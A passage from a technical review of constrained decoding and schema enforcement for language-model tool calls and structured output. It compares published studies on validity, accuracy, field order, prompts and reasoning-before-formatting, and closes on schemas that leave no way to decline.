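The names of published scores can be misleading. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports "executable accuracy" for calendar requests, but the checker only compares the values in the call with the expected ones, without booking a meeting.

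### The most that enforcement can add

Schema validity limits how much enforcement can improve the other scores. Let *v* be the share of calls that are valid without enforcement, and *c* the share that are correct. Masking never makes a valid call less likely, and this includes the valid but wrong ones, which make up *v* − *c* of the total. With enforcement, the share of correct calls can therefore be at most

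1 − (*v* − *c*) = *c* + (1 − *v*).

So the gain can't exceed 1 − *v*, the share of calls that were invalid. If 10% of a model's calls break the schema, enforcement can add at most ten percentage points, and only if every repaired call is correct. This limit assumes that the prompt and all other settings stay the same, and that the schema permits the right answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a list of tool names can exclude the option of calling nothing, which is sometimes the right answer.

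Verma also ran the Berkeley tests with the schema enforced. Accuracy changed by 0.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which already wrote only valid calls. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but accuracy only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

Of the calls that were valid without enforcement, 62% matched the answer key (52.0 / 84.5). If enforcement didn't change those calls, about 35% of the calls it repaired matched (5.5 / 15.5). The rate may be lower for repaired calls because the model broke the format more often on requests that were also harder in other ways. Verma doesn't report what happened to each call, so some could have got worse despite the net gain.

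Verma rightly excluded a fourth model, a reasoning model with its own call format, because the parser couldn't read that format. The model's measured rate of valid calls was only 20.5%, which made enforcement look as if it could help a great deal.

### Models that often break the format

Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, tested diffusion language models, which had much more to gain from constrained decoding. These models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at each step, usually those they predict with the highest confidence, instead of writing from left to right.

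An ordinary mask can't guarantee valid output when a model fills several positions at once, because tokens that are each allowed can combine into something invalid. Suppose the output must be a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, but the model can take the point from each and produce "..". Dang and Ermon's method therefore samples at each step from the model's predictions restricted to whole sequences that the schema's automaton accepts.

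The table shows their results for two models. xLAM is a collection of function-calling tasks, and the Berkeley tasks are those based on requests from real users. The last column divides the gain by the share of invalid calls, so a value of 1 would mean the gain reached the limit.

| Model, tasks and notation | Invalid without enforcement (%) | Correct (%) | Gain / invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|
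| Dream-7B, xLAM, JSON | 9.9 | 74.6 → 76.6 | 0.20 |
| Dream-7B, Berkeley, JSON | 13.3 | 63.9 → 71.5 | 0.57 |
| Dream-7B, Berkeley, JSON, random sampling | 68.8 | 22.3 → 69.0 | 0.68 |
| Dream-7B, Berkeley, Python | 64.0 | 22.4 → 69.7 | 0.74 |
| LLaDA-8B, Berkeley, JSON | 10.5 | 59.6 → 65.6 | 0.57 |
| LLaDA-8B, Berkeley, Python | 25.5 | 50.3 → 64.0 | 0.54 |

The largest gains are in the rows with the most invalid calls. Without enforcement, Dream scored 41.5 points lower on the Berkeley tasks in Python than in JSON. Enforcement reduced the difference to 1.8 points. Dream therefore usually picked the right call but failed to write it in the Python format. Errors of form may also explain some of the differences between notations in studies that don't use enforcement.

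Blocking invalid sequences caused only part of the gains. Dang and Ermon also recalculated the model's confidence in each position under the schema, which changes the order in which it fills the blanks. For Dream's Python calls on the Berkeley tasks, enforcing the schema with the old order raised accuracy from 22.4% to 61.5%, and the new order added another 8.2 points. For LLaDA's Python calls on xLAM, enforcing the schema with the old order lowered accuracy from 60.1% to 58.7%. The limit for ordinary masking is therefore only a rough guide to diffusion models.

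In the printed examples, enforcement corrected three calls. Without it, Dream wrote `PerPage` for an argument called `perPage`, misspelled `directed_by` as `ddirected_by`, and called `todo.complete` when the tool was `todo` and "complete" was one of its argument values.

Other calls followed the schema but still had wrong or missing values. When a user asked to set an air conditioner to cool mode, Dream set the fan to high, while the answer key had medium. For the sales tax on a purchase in San Francisco, it gave the state but left out the city and county, which the schema listed as optional. A third call failed because it gave the location as "Yosemite National Park, Mariposa, CA" and the key accepted only "Mariposa, CA". That failure seems to be more the key's fault than the model's.

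In two of their other tests, the gain in accuracy depended on what the constraint checked. In Countdown, a number puzzle, the automaton accepted only equations that reached the target, so every valid answer was correct, and Dream's score rose from 53.6% to 100%. Without the constraint, 27.8% of Dream's database queries broke the grammar, but enforcing the grammar raised accuracy only from 52.7% to 53.0%. Nearly all of the repaired queries must still have been wrong for some other reason.

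Schemas for tool calls usually contain only part of the right answer. They list the names of the tools and arguments, but seldom the arguments' values.

### Showing a specification or enforcing it

Errors of form are also common when a model has to remember how an interface works. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) had models write JavaScript that sends requests to web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. The basic prompt named the service but didn't include its documentation. The program that ran the code recorded each request without sending it, then compared it with the expected one.

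Enforcing the service's published specification reduced illegal addresses, methods and arguments to zero. On 395 artificial tasks, it raised the average share of correct requests by 209% when the model wrote the whole request, and by 143% when the prompt already supplied the address and method. These gains are relative, so 209% means about three times as many correct requests. That was possible only because the models were usually wrong without enforcement.

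Maninger and colleagues also tried adding the relevant documentation to the prompt. This raised correctness by 113% when the model wrote the whole request. It lowered correctness by 3% when the prompt supplied the address and method, because the documentation led models to include unnecessary arguments. Using documentation and constrained decoding together gave the largest average gain for whole requests (332%), but several models did worse with both than with neither.

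The study concerns code for programmers, not agents' tool calls. Tool calls usually come with a schema in the prompt, so the model relies less on memorized details and enforcement probably helps less.

### Renaming tools to suit the model

An invented tool name is also an error of form. Enforcement makes the model use the developer's name. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes PA-Tool, a method that needs no training and instead replaces the developer's name with one the model would have chosen.

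For each tool, they show the model only the description and ask it for a name, 32 times with some randomness. They then count how many of the other candidates closely resemble each one. Let *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) be the number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one name into another, and ℓ the length of the longest candidate. The score of candidate *s*ᵢ is

φ(*s*ᵢ) = the number of other candidates *s*ⱼ with *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) ≤ 0.2ℓ.

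If the longest candidate has 20 characters, names up to four changes apart count as similar. The candidate with the highest score becomes the new name, and the arguments are renamed the same way. Only the names in the schema change, so a simple table can translate the model's calls back into the developer's names.

In one example, the method renamed `Figlet`, a tool that converts text into ASCII fonts, to `ascii_converter`. Preparing new names for a collection of several hundred tools took at most 16 seconds. Three people with programming experience compared the old and new names for 199 tools. They preferred the new name in about half of their answers and the old one in about 10%.

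Lee and colleagues compared renaming with enforcement on RoTBench, a benchmark with 105 requests and 568 tools. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of requests with the correct tool, and the second is the percentage that also had the right set of argument names. Neither percentage depends on the argument values.

| Model | Original names | Renamed | Enforced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
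| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 / 7.6 | 18.1 / 10.5 | 65.7 / 16.2 | 61.9 / 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 / 20.0 | 55.2 / 21.9 | 78.1 / 31.4 | 76.2 / 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2 / 20.0 | 62.9 / 21.9 | 62.9 / 20.0 | 68.6 / 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 / 17.1 | 68.6 / 18.1 | 64.8 / 16.2 | 63.8 / 20.0 |

Enforcement helped the Qwen models most. Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct tool for 78.1% of requests, up from 49.5%, which Lee and colleagues attribute to removing format errors. The Llama models gained only 6.7 points each. Once the engine enforced the names, renaming improved the choice of tool for only one of the four models. Each request counts for about one point, so differences of two or three points mean little.

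The effect on arguments was weaker because the enforced schema listed the tool names but accepted any object as the arguments. Enforcement made Qwen2.5-7B choose the correct tool more often, but about 40% of its calls to the correct tool had the right argument names with or without enforcement. Renaming could help with the arguments, which the schema left open, and it raised Qwen2.5-3B's second score from 16.2% to 26.7%. A schema that also listed the required arguments would probably have removed much of renaming's advantage.

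The 28.6-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B may not come from enforcement alone, because the output format also changed. The original prompt asked for a thought, an action and its input as lines of text. The enforced output was a JSON object with no field for the thought, so it lost the short reasoning trace.

Renaming can reduce some errors that a list of permitted names doesn't prevent. On another benchmark, MetaTool, Llama-3.1-8B named 80% fewer nonexistent tools with renaming and made 19% to 24% fewer wrong choices among real tools, depending on the type of mistake. Renaming had less effect on whole tasks. In simulated customer service, where success depends on the final state of a database, it raised the share of tasks completed from 9.7% to 11.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.8% to 9.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

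### Valid calls with missing content

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 handmade tasks. The share of valid outputs ranged from 79% to 100% across models without constrained decoding, and was 100% for every model with either of the two constrained decoding engines tested.

In a receipt task, two models wrote prices as quoted text, such as "4.98", where the schema required numbers. Enforcement corrected the type, and all the values were then right. Another request needed a web search followed by an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without enforcement. Enforcement didn't add the email because the schema required only that there be at least one call. A stricter schema could have required two, but developers seldom know in advance how many calls a request will need.

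With enforcement, Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The function-call score depends on whether the required arguments are present, which a constrained decoding engine can ensure by itself, and not on whether they make sense.

This weakens the study's most striking comparison, in which Llama-3.2-1B with enforcement outscored the 3-billion-parameter version without it on content, 0.986 to 0.777. Enforcement raised the smaller model's average content score from 0.771, and it raised the larger model's to 0.991. But only six of the 14 tasks come with expected values, and three of those are function-calling tasks scored in this lenient way, so much of the gain in content may simply be the gain in validity, counted again.

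### Lists of permitted values, and a vendor's test

A schema can also correct some wrong values if the developer lists the permitted ones. In *Structured Generation for Tool Calling*, Picard describes a user who wanted rock songs "from the '19". Without schema enforcement, Qwen3-4B searched for songs from 1991. The tool accepted only the years 2010 to 2019, so enforcement ruled out 1991, and the model chose 2019 instead. If the tool had accepted older songs, enforcement would not have prevented the mistake, because 1991 would have been a valid value.

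Picard works for .txt, which sells constrained decoding software, and tested the company's product dotlambda on one part of the Berkeley leaderboard. The product reduced the failure rate by more than 10% for every model tested, and most for the smallest. If this is a relative reduction, it can be small in absolute terms. For example, a 10% relative reduction would lower a 30% failure rate to 27%. A vendor's test of its own product is also weaker evidence than an independent test, although the direction of the result agrees with the other studies.

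The models without enforcement could retry up to twice after an invalid call, which makes the comparison fairer. Qwen3-0.6B recovered on none of the 161 tasks it retried, Qwen3-1.7B on 9 of 65, and Qwen3-4B on 8 of 26. Picard describes these retries as a "re-roll" and doesn't mention showing the model what was wrong, which might have made them more successful.

Before the test, Picard corrected some tool definitions whose lists of permitted values omitted the value in the answer key. With the original lists, enforcement would have made the right answer impossible. A developer who turns on enforcement has to look for the same kind of mistake, because the model can no longer work around a faulty schema.

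### When JSON mode stops everything

Two studies report that enforcement made results worse. In *FlowMind*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used four strategies to have Qwen3-8B solve a task with tools and record the steps as a reusable workflow. Three of the strategies worked with JSON mode off, but none worked with it on.

This is very weak evidence, since the comparison appears to rest on a single task. JSON mode also doesn't enforce a tool's schema. Without JSON mode, a lenient program searched the model's text for usable calls and asked for corrections when it found none, so the two conditions differed in more than the constraint.

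Liu and colleagues conclude that strict JSON suppresses reasoning that small models need in order to call tools. But in one of their printed prompts, they ask for the reasoning inside the JSON object, which JSON mode would allow. They also report that the model often wrote malformed or incomplete JSON with the constraint on. A length limit could explain the incomplete outputs, but a working constrained decoding engine can't produce malformed ones. A fault in the serving software, or a conflict between JSON mode and the model's own call format, could explain the failures as well as suppressed reasoning could.

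### A calendar test where every call was valid

Ray's calendar test is larger, and its result is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B received 200 requests to schedule a meeting, each with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. In one mode the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other an engine enforced a schema for the same call. All the calls were valid in both modes, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% with prompting to 48.0% with enforcement.

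| Result | Prompt only | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 183 | 96 |
| Only the duration wrong | 8 | 102 |
| Only the topic wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Several values wrong | 2 | 2 |

In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The enforced call had the right date, time, attendee and topic, but its duration was 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted.

If every call was already valid, a mask that blocks only invalid tokens should have changed almost nothing. The errors were also too specific to come from a general loss of ability, since mistakes about the topic became rarer. Something else probably differed between the two modes.

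The prompt may have differed between the modes with and without enforcement. Ray prints one template, which names the tool but none of its six arguments. Without enforcement, the model still wrote all six names correctly in all 200 calls, including `start_time` and `duration_minutes`. It could hardly have guessed them, so the prompt in that mode must have contained more than the template. It is unclear whether the enforced mode used the same prompt.

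Constrained decoding may also have changed the order of the arguments. The schema lists the title, date and start time before the duration, and many engines enforce the schema's order. Ray doesn't report which order the model used without constraints. If it normally wrote the duration earlier, enforcing the schema's order would have changed the text before the duration, and a number in that text, such as the start time, could have influenced the duration.

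The engine's handling of spaces could also explain the result. If an engine forbids the space that a model normally writes after a colon, the model has to begin the number in an unfamiliar context. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that constraints that don't match a model's usual tokens can make it much less accurate. Ray doesn't say which spaces and line breaks the engine allowed. Ray also didn't repeat the calendar test on a second engine, so a software fault is possible too.

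One way to narrow down the cause would be to check whether the engine accepts the 183 correct calls from the prompt-only mode exactly as the model wrote them. If it rejects any, it enforces more than the schema requires; otherwise, the prompt is the most likely cause. Until someone runs this check, the test is good evidence that a complete system can lose almost half of its correct calls while its validity stays at 100%, but weak evidence that masking is the cause.

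### Right answers in unusable JSON

Ray's main experiment used short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas, with 1,000 problems for each of three small models. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid. Enforcing a schema with a single answer field raised this to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

Most of that loss would not matter to a program that can read only valid JSON, because it would have rejected many of the right answers in the prompt-only mode anyway. If only usable answers count, the score fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. But the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A program that checks only the schema would therefore reject many of the wrong answers in the prompt-only mode, but accept nearly all of them under constrained decoding.

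Results also varied widely between models, despite the one-point average. The share of usable right answers fell by 6.1 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 12.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It rose by about 16 points for SmolLM2-1.7B, because more than half of that model's outputs had been invalid. Results varied by problem type as well. On logic problems, where only a third of the outputs had been valid, the share of usable right answers rose from 27.2% to 33.3%. On object-tracking problems, where 98.7% had already been valid, it fell from 29.0% to 16.5%.

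The gains are consistent with the limit, but masking alone doesn't explain the losses. The losses also aren't confined to the very smallest models, since Qwen2.5-3B fell from 39.0% to 23.7% in a separate run.

In a smaller test with four models, Ray compared other ways of getting valid JSON. With a schema that required only the answer, 26.8% of responses were usable and correct. This rose to 36.5% when the schema also had a rationale field, and to 40.7% when the model solved the problem in free text and the answer was put into JSON afterwards. Each model had only 20 problems of each type, but the order of the results suggests that these models needed to work through a problem before giving an answer.

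## Does asking for a format weaken the model's reasoning?

Developers who enforce a schema usually describe it in the prompt as well. If accuracy then drops, the cause may be the mask or the prompt, which requires the model to solve a problem and fill in a form at the same time. Comparing free text with enforced JSON doesn't show which is responsible.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the debate with comparisons of this kind. Its reasoning tasks were school mathematics, tracking objects that people swap, and joining the last letters of four names. The models answered either in free text or in a format with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the five models.

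| Model and task | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mathematics | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, last letters | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, last letters | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, last letters | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

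Tam and colleagues concluded that format requirements weaken reasoning, and that stricter ones generally weaken it more.

### Unequal comparisons

Field order caused much of the damage in JSON mode. On the last-letter puzzle, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer first, so the reasoning came too late to affect it. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, found that Google's software sorted the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". Castillo renamed the answer field "solution", which sorts after "reasoning", and improved the prompts. With the schema enforced, Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 93.0% in mathematics and 81.3% on the last-letter puzzle, close to its free-text scores of 93.7% and 82.7%. On the object-tracking task, it still scored lower with the schema enforced (86.2%) than in free text (97.2%).

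The prompts differed too. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, found that a prompt behind Llama's low JSON-mode score contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or give a schema. When Kurt ran the last-letter puzzle with a prompt that showed the required JSON and an example, Llama scored 73% without enforcement and 77% with it. Kurt works for .txt, the vendor whose product Picard tested. The enforced schema accepted only answers of four capital letters, so some of the four-point gain may come from ruling out answers of the wrong length.

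Formatting errors also explain part of the original losses. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% in mathematics when the prompt asked for JSON with a particular schema, but 60% of those outputs could not be parsed. It scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without a schema. Tam and colleagues found much smaller effects when they tested schema enforcement on a newer model, gpt-4o-mini, which lost about three points in mathematics and one on object tracking, and gained three on last letters.

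### Separating the request from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two possible causes separately. They gave ten models the same tasks in three conditions: free text, a prompt that asked for a format, and the same prompt with the format enforced. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents. The tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments.

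The table shows the average results for mathematics, science and logic, with the models' thinking modes turned off. The last two columns give the change from free text in percentage points.

| Model | Free text (%) | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
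| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (only JSON enforced) | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (only JSON enforced) | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

For the first six models, which have open weights, Lee and colleagues compared the conditions using identical prompts that included the grammar and two examples. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect appeared with the prompt alone, and in the other three it appeared only under enforcement.

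Enforcing the format has a larger effect than the average suggests in one case that matters for tool calls. In mathematics, asking the six open models for JSON lowered scores by 6.6 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 4.3. Lee and colleagues are right that the request is the main cause, but enforcement accounts for about two-fifths of the total drop in this case.

Three of the four closed models lost nothing when asked for a format. When the format was enforced, the exception was GPT-5.4 nano, whose mathematics score fell from 88.9% to 29.5% with XML. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. With enforced JSON, it lost two points in science but gained two in mathematics and four in logic. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model's training in structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to other grammars.

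Asking for LaTeX also made the writing worse. A judging model's scores for the writing of five models fell by 5 to 16 points. The scores stayed low when Lee and colleagues removed the markup before judging, so the judge wasn't simply penalizing the notation.

One probable reason for the losses is that models write less when they have to fill in a format. The formatted response was shorter than the free-text one in 71% of pairs, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often in the pairs whose lengths differed most, whichever response was longer. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results with thinking modes, which let a model reason at length before it fills in the format.

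All these scores measure reasoning, so a right answer counts even if its format is broken. With enforcement, the share of the open models' outputs that were valid rose from 55.7% to 92.2%, while the share of answers that were right fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be valid, a program that can read only valid output would receive a right answer it could use about 32% of the time without enforcement and 51% of the time with it.

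### Why a mask should not lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that, under certain conditions, a mask can't reduce a model's expected accuracy. Suppose the model has finished reasoning, and the right answer consists of the tokens *s*₁ to *s*_T. Let *p*ₜ be the probability the model gives to *s*ₜ when everything before it is right. Without a mask, the model writes the right answer with probability

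*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T.

Now let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step *t*. If the mask allows *s*ₜ, renormalizing raises its probability to *p*ₜ / *Z*ₜ. The probability of the right answer becomes

*P*_mask = *P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_T) ≥ *P*,

because no *Z*ₜ can be greater than 1. When the mask in the Oslo application ruled out `get_forecast`, for example, *Z* was 0.36. If the model would never have written a forbidden token, every *Z*ₜ is 1 and the mask changes nothing.

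The mathematics is simple and correct. Whether it applies to a real system depends on its assumptions.

The proof assumes, first, that the grammar allows the right answer. It treats this answer as a single sequence of tokens, but several sequences may be right, such as "28" and "28.00", or the same JSON with and without spaces. The mask makes the allowed sequences more probable and the others impossible, so accuracy can fall if the scoring accepts versions that the mask forbids. In a common example that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, a model wraps its JSON in Markdown code-block marks. They count such an answer as wrong, and advise anyone who would accept it to allow it in the schema.

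The reasoning also has to be the same with and without the mask. This holds if the model reasons before enforcement begins, but if the reasoning is a field in the JSON, the mask can change it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint may then exclude good reasoning as well as bad, so it could help or hurt.

Equal prompts and equal required formats are up to the experimenter, and the early comparisons did not have them.

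The proof also assumes that the software samples tokens at random, but most of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With greedy decoding, if the original output was right and the grammar allows all of its tokens, the mask never removes the top choice, so the output stays the same.

The extra harm from enforcement in *The Format Tax* doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof's first two assumptions don't hold there. Right answers counted even when the format was broken, and the models reasoned inside the format. The grammars also restricted that reasoning. The XML grammar allowed no angle brackets in the text, so a model could not write "x < 3" while solving a problem. In a JSON string, a model has to double the backslash in `\sqrt`, the LaTeX command for a square root. *The Format Tax* doesn't test whether these restrictions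 matter, but they could explain why enforcing JSON and XML did more harm in mathematics than on average.

### The gains in experiments

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, with and without format enforcement, using the same prompt and required format in both cases. They distinguish format constraints, which enforce the JSON but accept any text as the answer, from validity constraints, which also use what is known about the answer. For example, if the task is to join the last letters of four names, a validity constraint can require a four-letter string.

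The table shows results on the last-letter puzzle. The three percentages in each cell are accuracy without enforcement, with the format constraint, and with both constraints.

| Model | Reasoning inside the JSON | Reasoning before the JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 → 1.8 → 2.0 | 53.6 → 53.6 → 71.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 → 35.8 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 42.6 → 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 → 75.6 → 79.6 | 72.0 → 72.0 → 76.4 |
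| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 → 86.7 → 88.9 | 87.6 → 87.6 → 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 → 92.7 → 93.3 | 93.9 → 94.7 → 95.7 |

The format constraint did not lower accuracy for any of the ten models, in either arrangement, on this puzzle or on a harder one with eight names. The large accuracy gains came from models that often broke the format, and these gains would be smaller if the scoring accepted JSON wrapped in code fences.

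The validity constraint sometimes changed the answer itself. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then combined them as "oya". The schema required four letters, which led the model to write "oyaa" instead. Lists of permitted values can correct a tool call in the same way, but few schemas contain as much information about the right answer as this one.

### How Ray's result could fit

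In Ray's calendar test, enforcement nearly halved the share of correct calls, which seems to contradict the proof. Ray doesn't give enough detail to determine the cause, so the following explanations are inferences.

Greedy decoding alone can't be responsible, because with the same prompt it would have reproduced every correct call that the engine allowed, but it could have enlarged a small effect. Suppose the model gives the correct duration, 30, a probability of 55% and 180 a probability of 45%, and a slight change in the preceding text swaps those probabilities. Accuracy would fall by ten points with random sampling, but from 100% to zero with greedy decoding.

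A grammar that forbids the model's usual spacing could greatly reduce accuracy without contradicting the proof. Suppose the model puts a space after the colon in 90% of calls, and gets the duration right 95% of the time with the space but only 50% of the time without it. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5%. If the engine forbids the space, accuracy drops to 50%, although every call passes the schema check in both cases. The proof still holds for each permitted sequence, since correct calls without the space rise from 5% to 50% of all calls. Accuracy falls because the engine no longer allows the correct calls with a space, which were 85.5% of the total.

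The prompts may also have differed, a possibility the proof doesn't cover. Still, the pattern of errors slightly favors the grammar explanation. The duration was wrong in every failed call under enforcement, and it is the only numeric argument in Ray's schema. The others are strings, which begin with a quotation mark, so a fault in how the engine handles the start of a number would affect only the duration.

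Ray's main experiment is easier to reconcile with the proof because its enforced schema had a single answer field, which left no room for reasoning. On two-step arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. When the prompt asked for JSON without enforcing it, two thirds of the outputs on these problems were invalid, perhaps because the models wrote their working around the answer.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

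If models struggle because they have to reason and format at once, the two tasks can be separated. The model first answers in free text, and then another call to a model converts the answer to the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this improved accuracy in 42 of their 72 combinations and reduced it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points over a single pass. Compared with free text, Qwen3-8B lost 8 points in mathematics and 11 in logic with one pass. With two passes, it lost one point in mathematics and gained one in logic.

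Some of the gain from a second pass may come from the model having another chance to answer, rather than from recovering accuracy lost to the format. The second call included the question again, and on science questions Qwen3-8B scored seven points higher with two passes than in free text alone. A second pass also takes longer and roughly doubles the number of tokens.

Thinking modes had a larger average effect, a gain of 9.2 points, but reduced accuracy in 11 of the 72 combinations. Part of that gain comes from thinking itself, which also raises scores in free text. On the writing assignments, thinking did not close the gap and sometimes widened it. Most of the loss remained even with examples and a description of the schema in the prompt.

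The remaining method needs only one pass. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) starts enforcing the format at a trigger token, much as structural tags do for a call. In the *Constrained Decoding* experiments, the trigger was the model's ordinary end-of-text marker. When the model generates this marker, the program makes it continue with the JSON answer instead of stopping, so the model doesn't have to produce a special tag. The method usually adds fewer than 15 tokens.

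The next table compares the three arrangements, all with the format and validity constraints. Each cell gives accuracy on school mathematics first, then on the last-letter puzzle with four names. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, did the second pass.

| Model | Reasoning field in the JSON (%) | Second pass (%) | Trigger token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 71.8 / 2.0 | 77.1 / 71.3 | 77.8 / 71.0 |
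| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4 / 9.8 | 74.8 / 68.9 | 75.8 / 65.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.7 / 43.8 | 84.4 / 54.1 | 86.7 / 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 / 79.6 | 90.1 / 73.5 | 91.4 / 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9 / 88.9 | 92.6 / 91.6 | 93.9 / 92.8 |

Llama and the smallest Qwen model gain most from reasoning outside the JSON. On the last-letter puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 73 tokens when it reasoned in a JSON field and 157 when it reasoned before writing the JSON, so it may have skipped most of the work in the first case. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on that puzzle with its reasoning inside the JSON. For the newer and larger models, the arrangement changes scores by only a few points.

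### What carries over to tool calls

Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling. They studied formats that only affect how an answer looks, whereas a tool schema also rules out some wrong calls. They tested no tool calls, and a fair baseline would be hard to build because a tool call has no natural free-text version.

Choosing a tool is more like classification than mathematics, and formats do less harm to classification. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 41.6% to 84.9% when it had to pick a diagnosis from 49 diseases. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 models and report that constrained decoding often made instruction-tuned models, the kind that most agents use, worse at generating text but left their classification stable. Verma's results are also consistent with this, since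 enforcement did not change accuracy for the two models that already wrote valid calls.

Some arguments, however, require reasoning. A model can copy "Oslo" from the request, but it has to calculate the date of "the second Friday after Easter". If it starts on the JSON immediately, it can't work through that calculation first, and mistakes about time were already the most common argument errors for the strong models in *PluginEval*.

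Most tool-call interfaces let the model reason in text before it makes a call. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Willison, function calling can return text along with a call, whereas Structured Outputs returns only JSON. Structural tags also allow both in vLLM, according to Red Hat (2025). With function calling or structural tags, the model can therefore reason first without a second pass or a new decoding method. If an application accepts only JSON, the nearest substitute is a required reasoning field placed before the other arguments, although the small models in the table above used such a field poorly.

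Turning off strict mode would not remove the larger drop in performance that Lee and colleagues measured, because the tool schemas and the instructions for writing calls would still be in the prompt. It would also leave the calls unprotected against format errors.

None of these studies has properly tested a second pass on tool calls. Ray's calendar test includes a version called delayed packaging, but a program produced its calls by rewriting the prompt-only calls in the required form, so both versions had to get the same score, 91.5%.

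## Can a schema keep an agent from declining, or from using tools at all?

A schema can also determine whether the model calls a tool. If the grammar accepts only tool calls, the model can't decline when no tool fits. If it accepts only a final answer in JSON, the model may be unable to call a tool. The output passes the schema check in both cases.

### A grammar with no way to decline

Suppose a user asks the Oslo application for train times. Neither `get_weather` nor `get_climate` can help, so the model should say so. If an engine allows only calls to these two tools, every possible output is wrong.

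Setting the tool choice to "required" can accidentally keep an agent from declining to use tools, because it makes the model produce at least one call, according to vLLM's *Tool Calling*. The automatic setting with `strict: true` on at least one tool suits most agents better, because vLLM then enforces the schema for a call's arguments but still lets the model reply in text.

Some applications have no room for a text reply. A router, for example, is a model that only names the right tool for a request. Its list of permitted names has to include a way to decline:

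```json
{"enum": ["get_weather", "get_climate", "none"]}
```

If the server requires a tool call, the developer can add a tool that the agent calls only to report that no other tool fits, much like Relign's deferring actions.

### Why a "none" option may not be enough

A model can decline in many ways, but the list permits only one of them. For the request about train times, the probabilities might be:

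| Start of the response | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't look up trains" | 0.35 | 0 |
| "There is no suitable tool" | 0.15 | 0 |
| `none` | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| `get_weather` | 0.25 | 0.50 |
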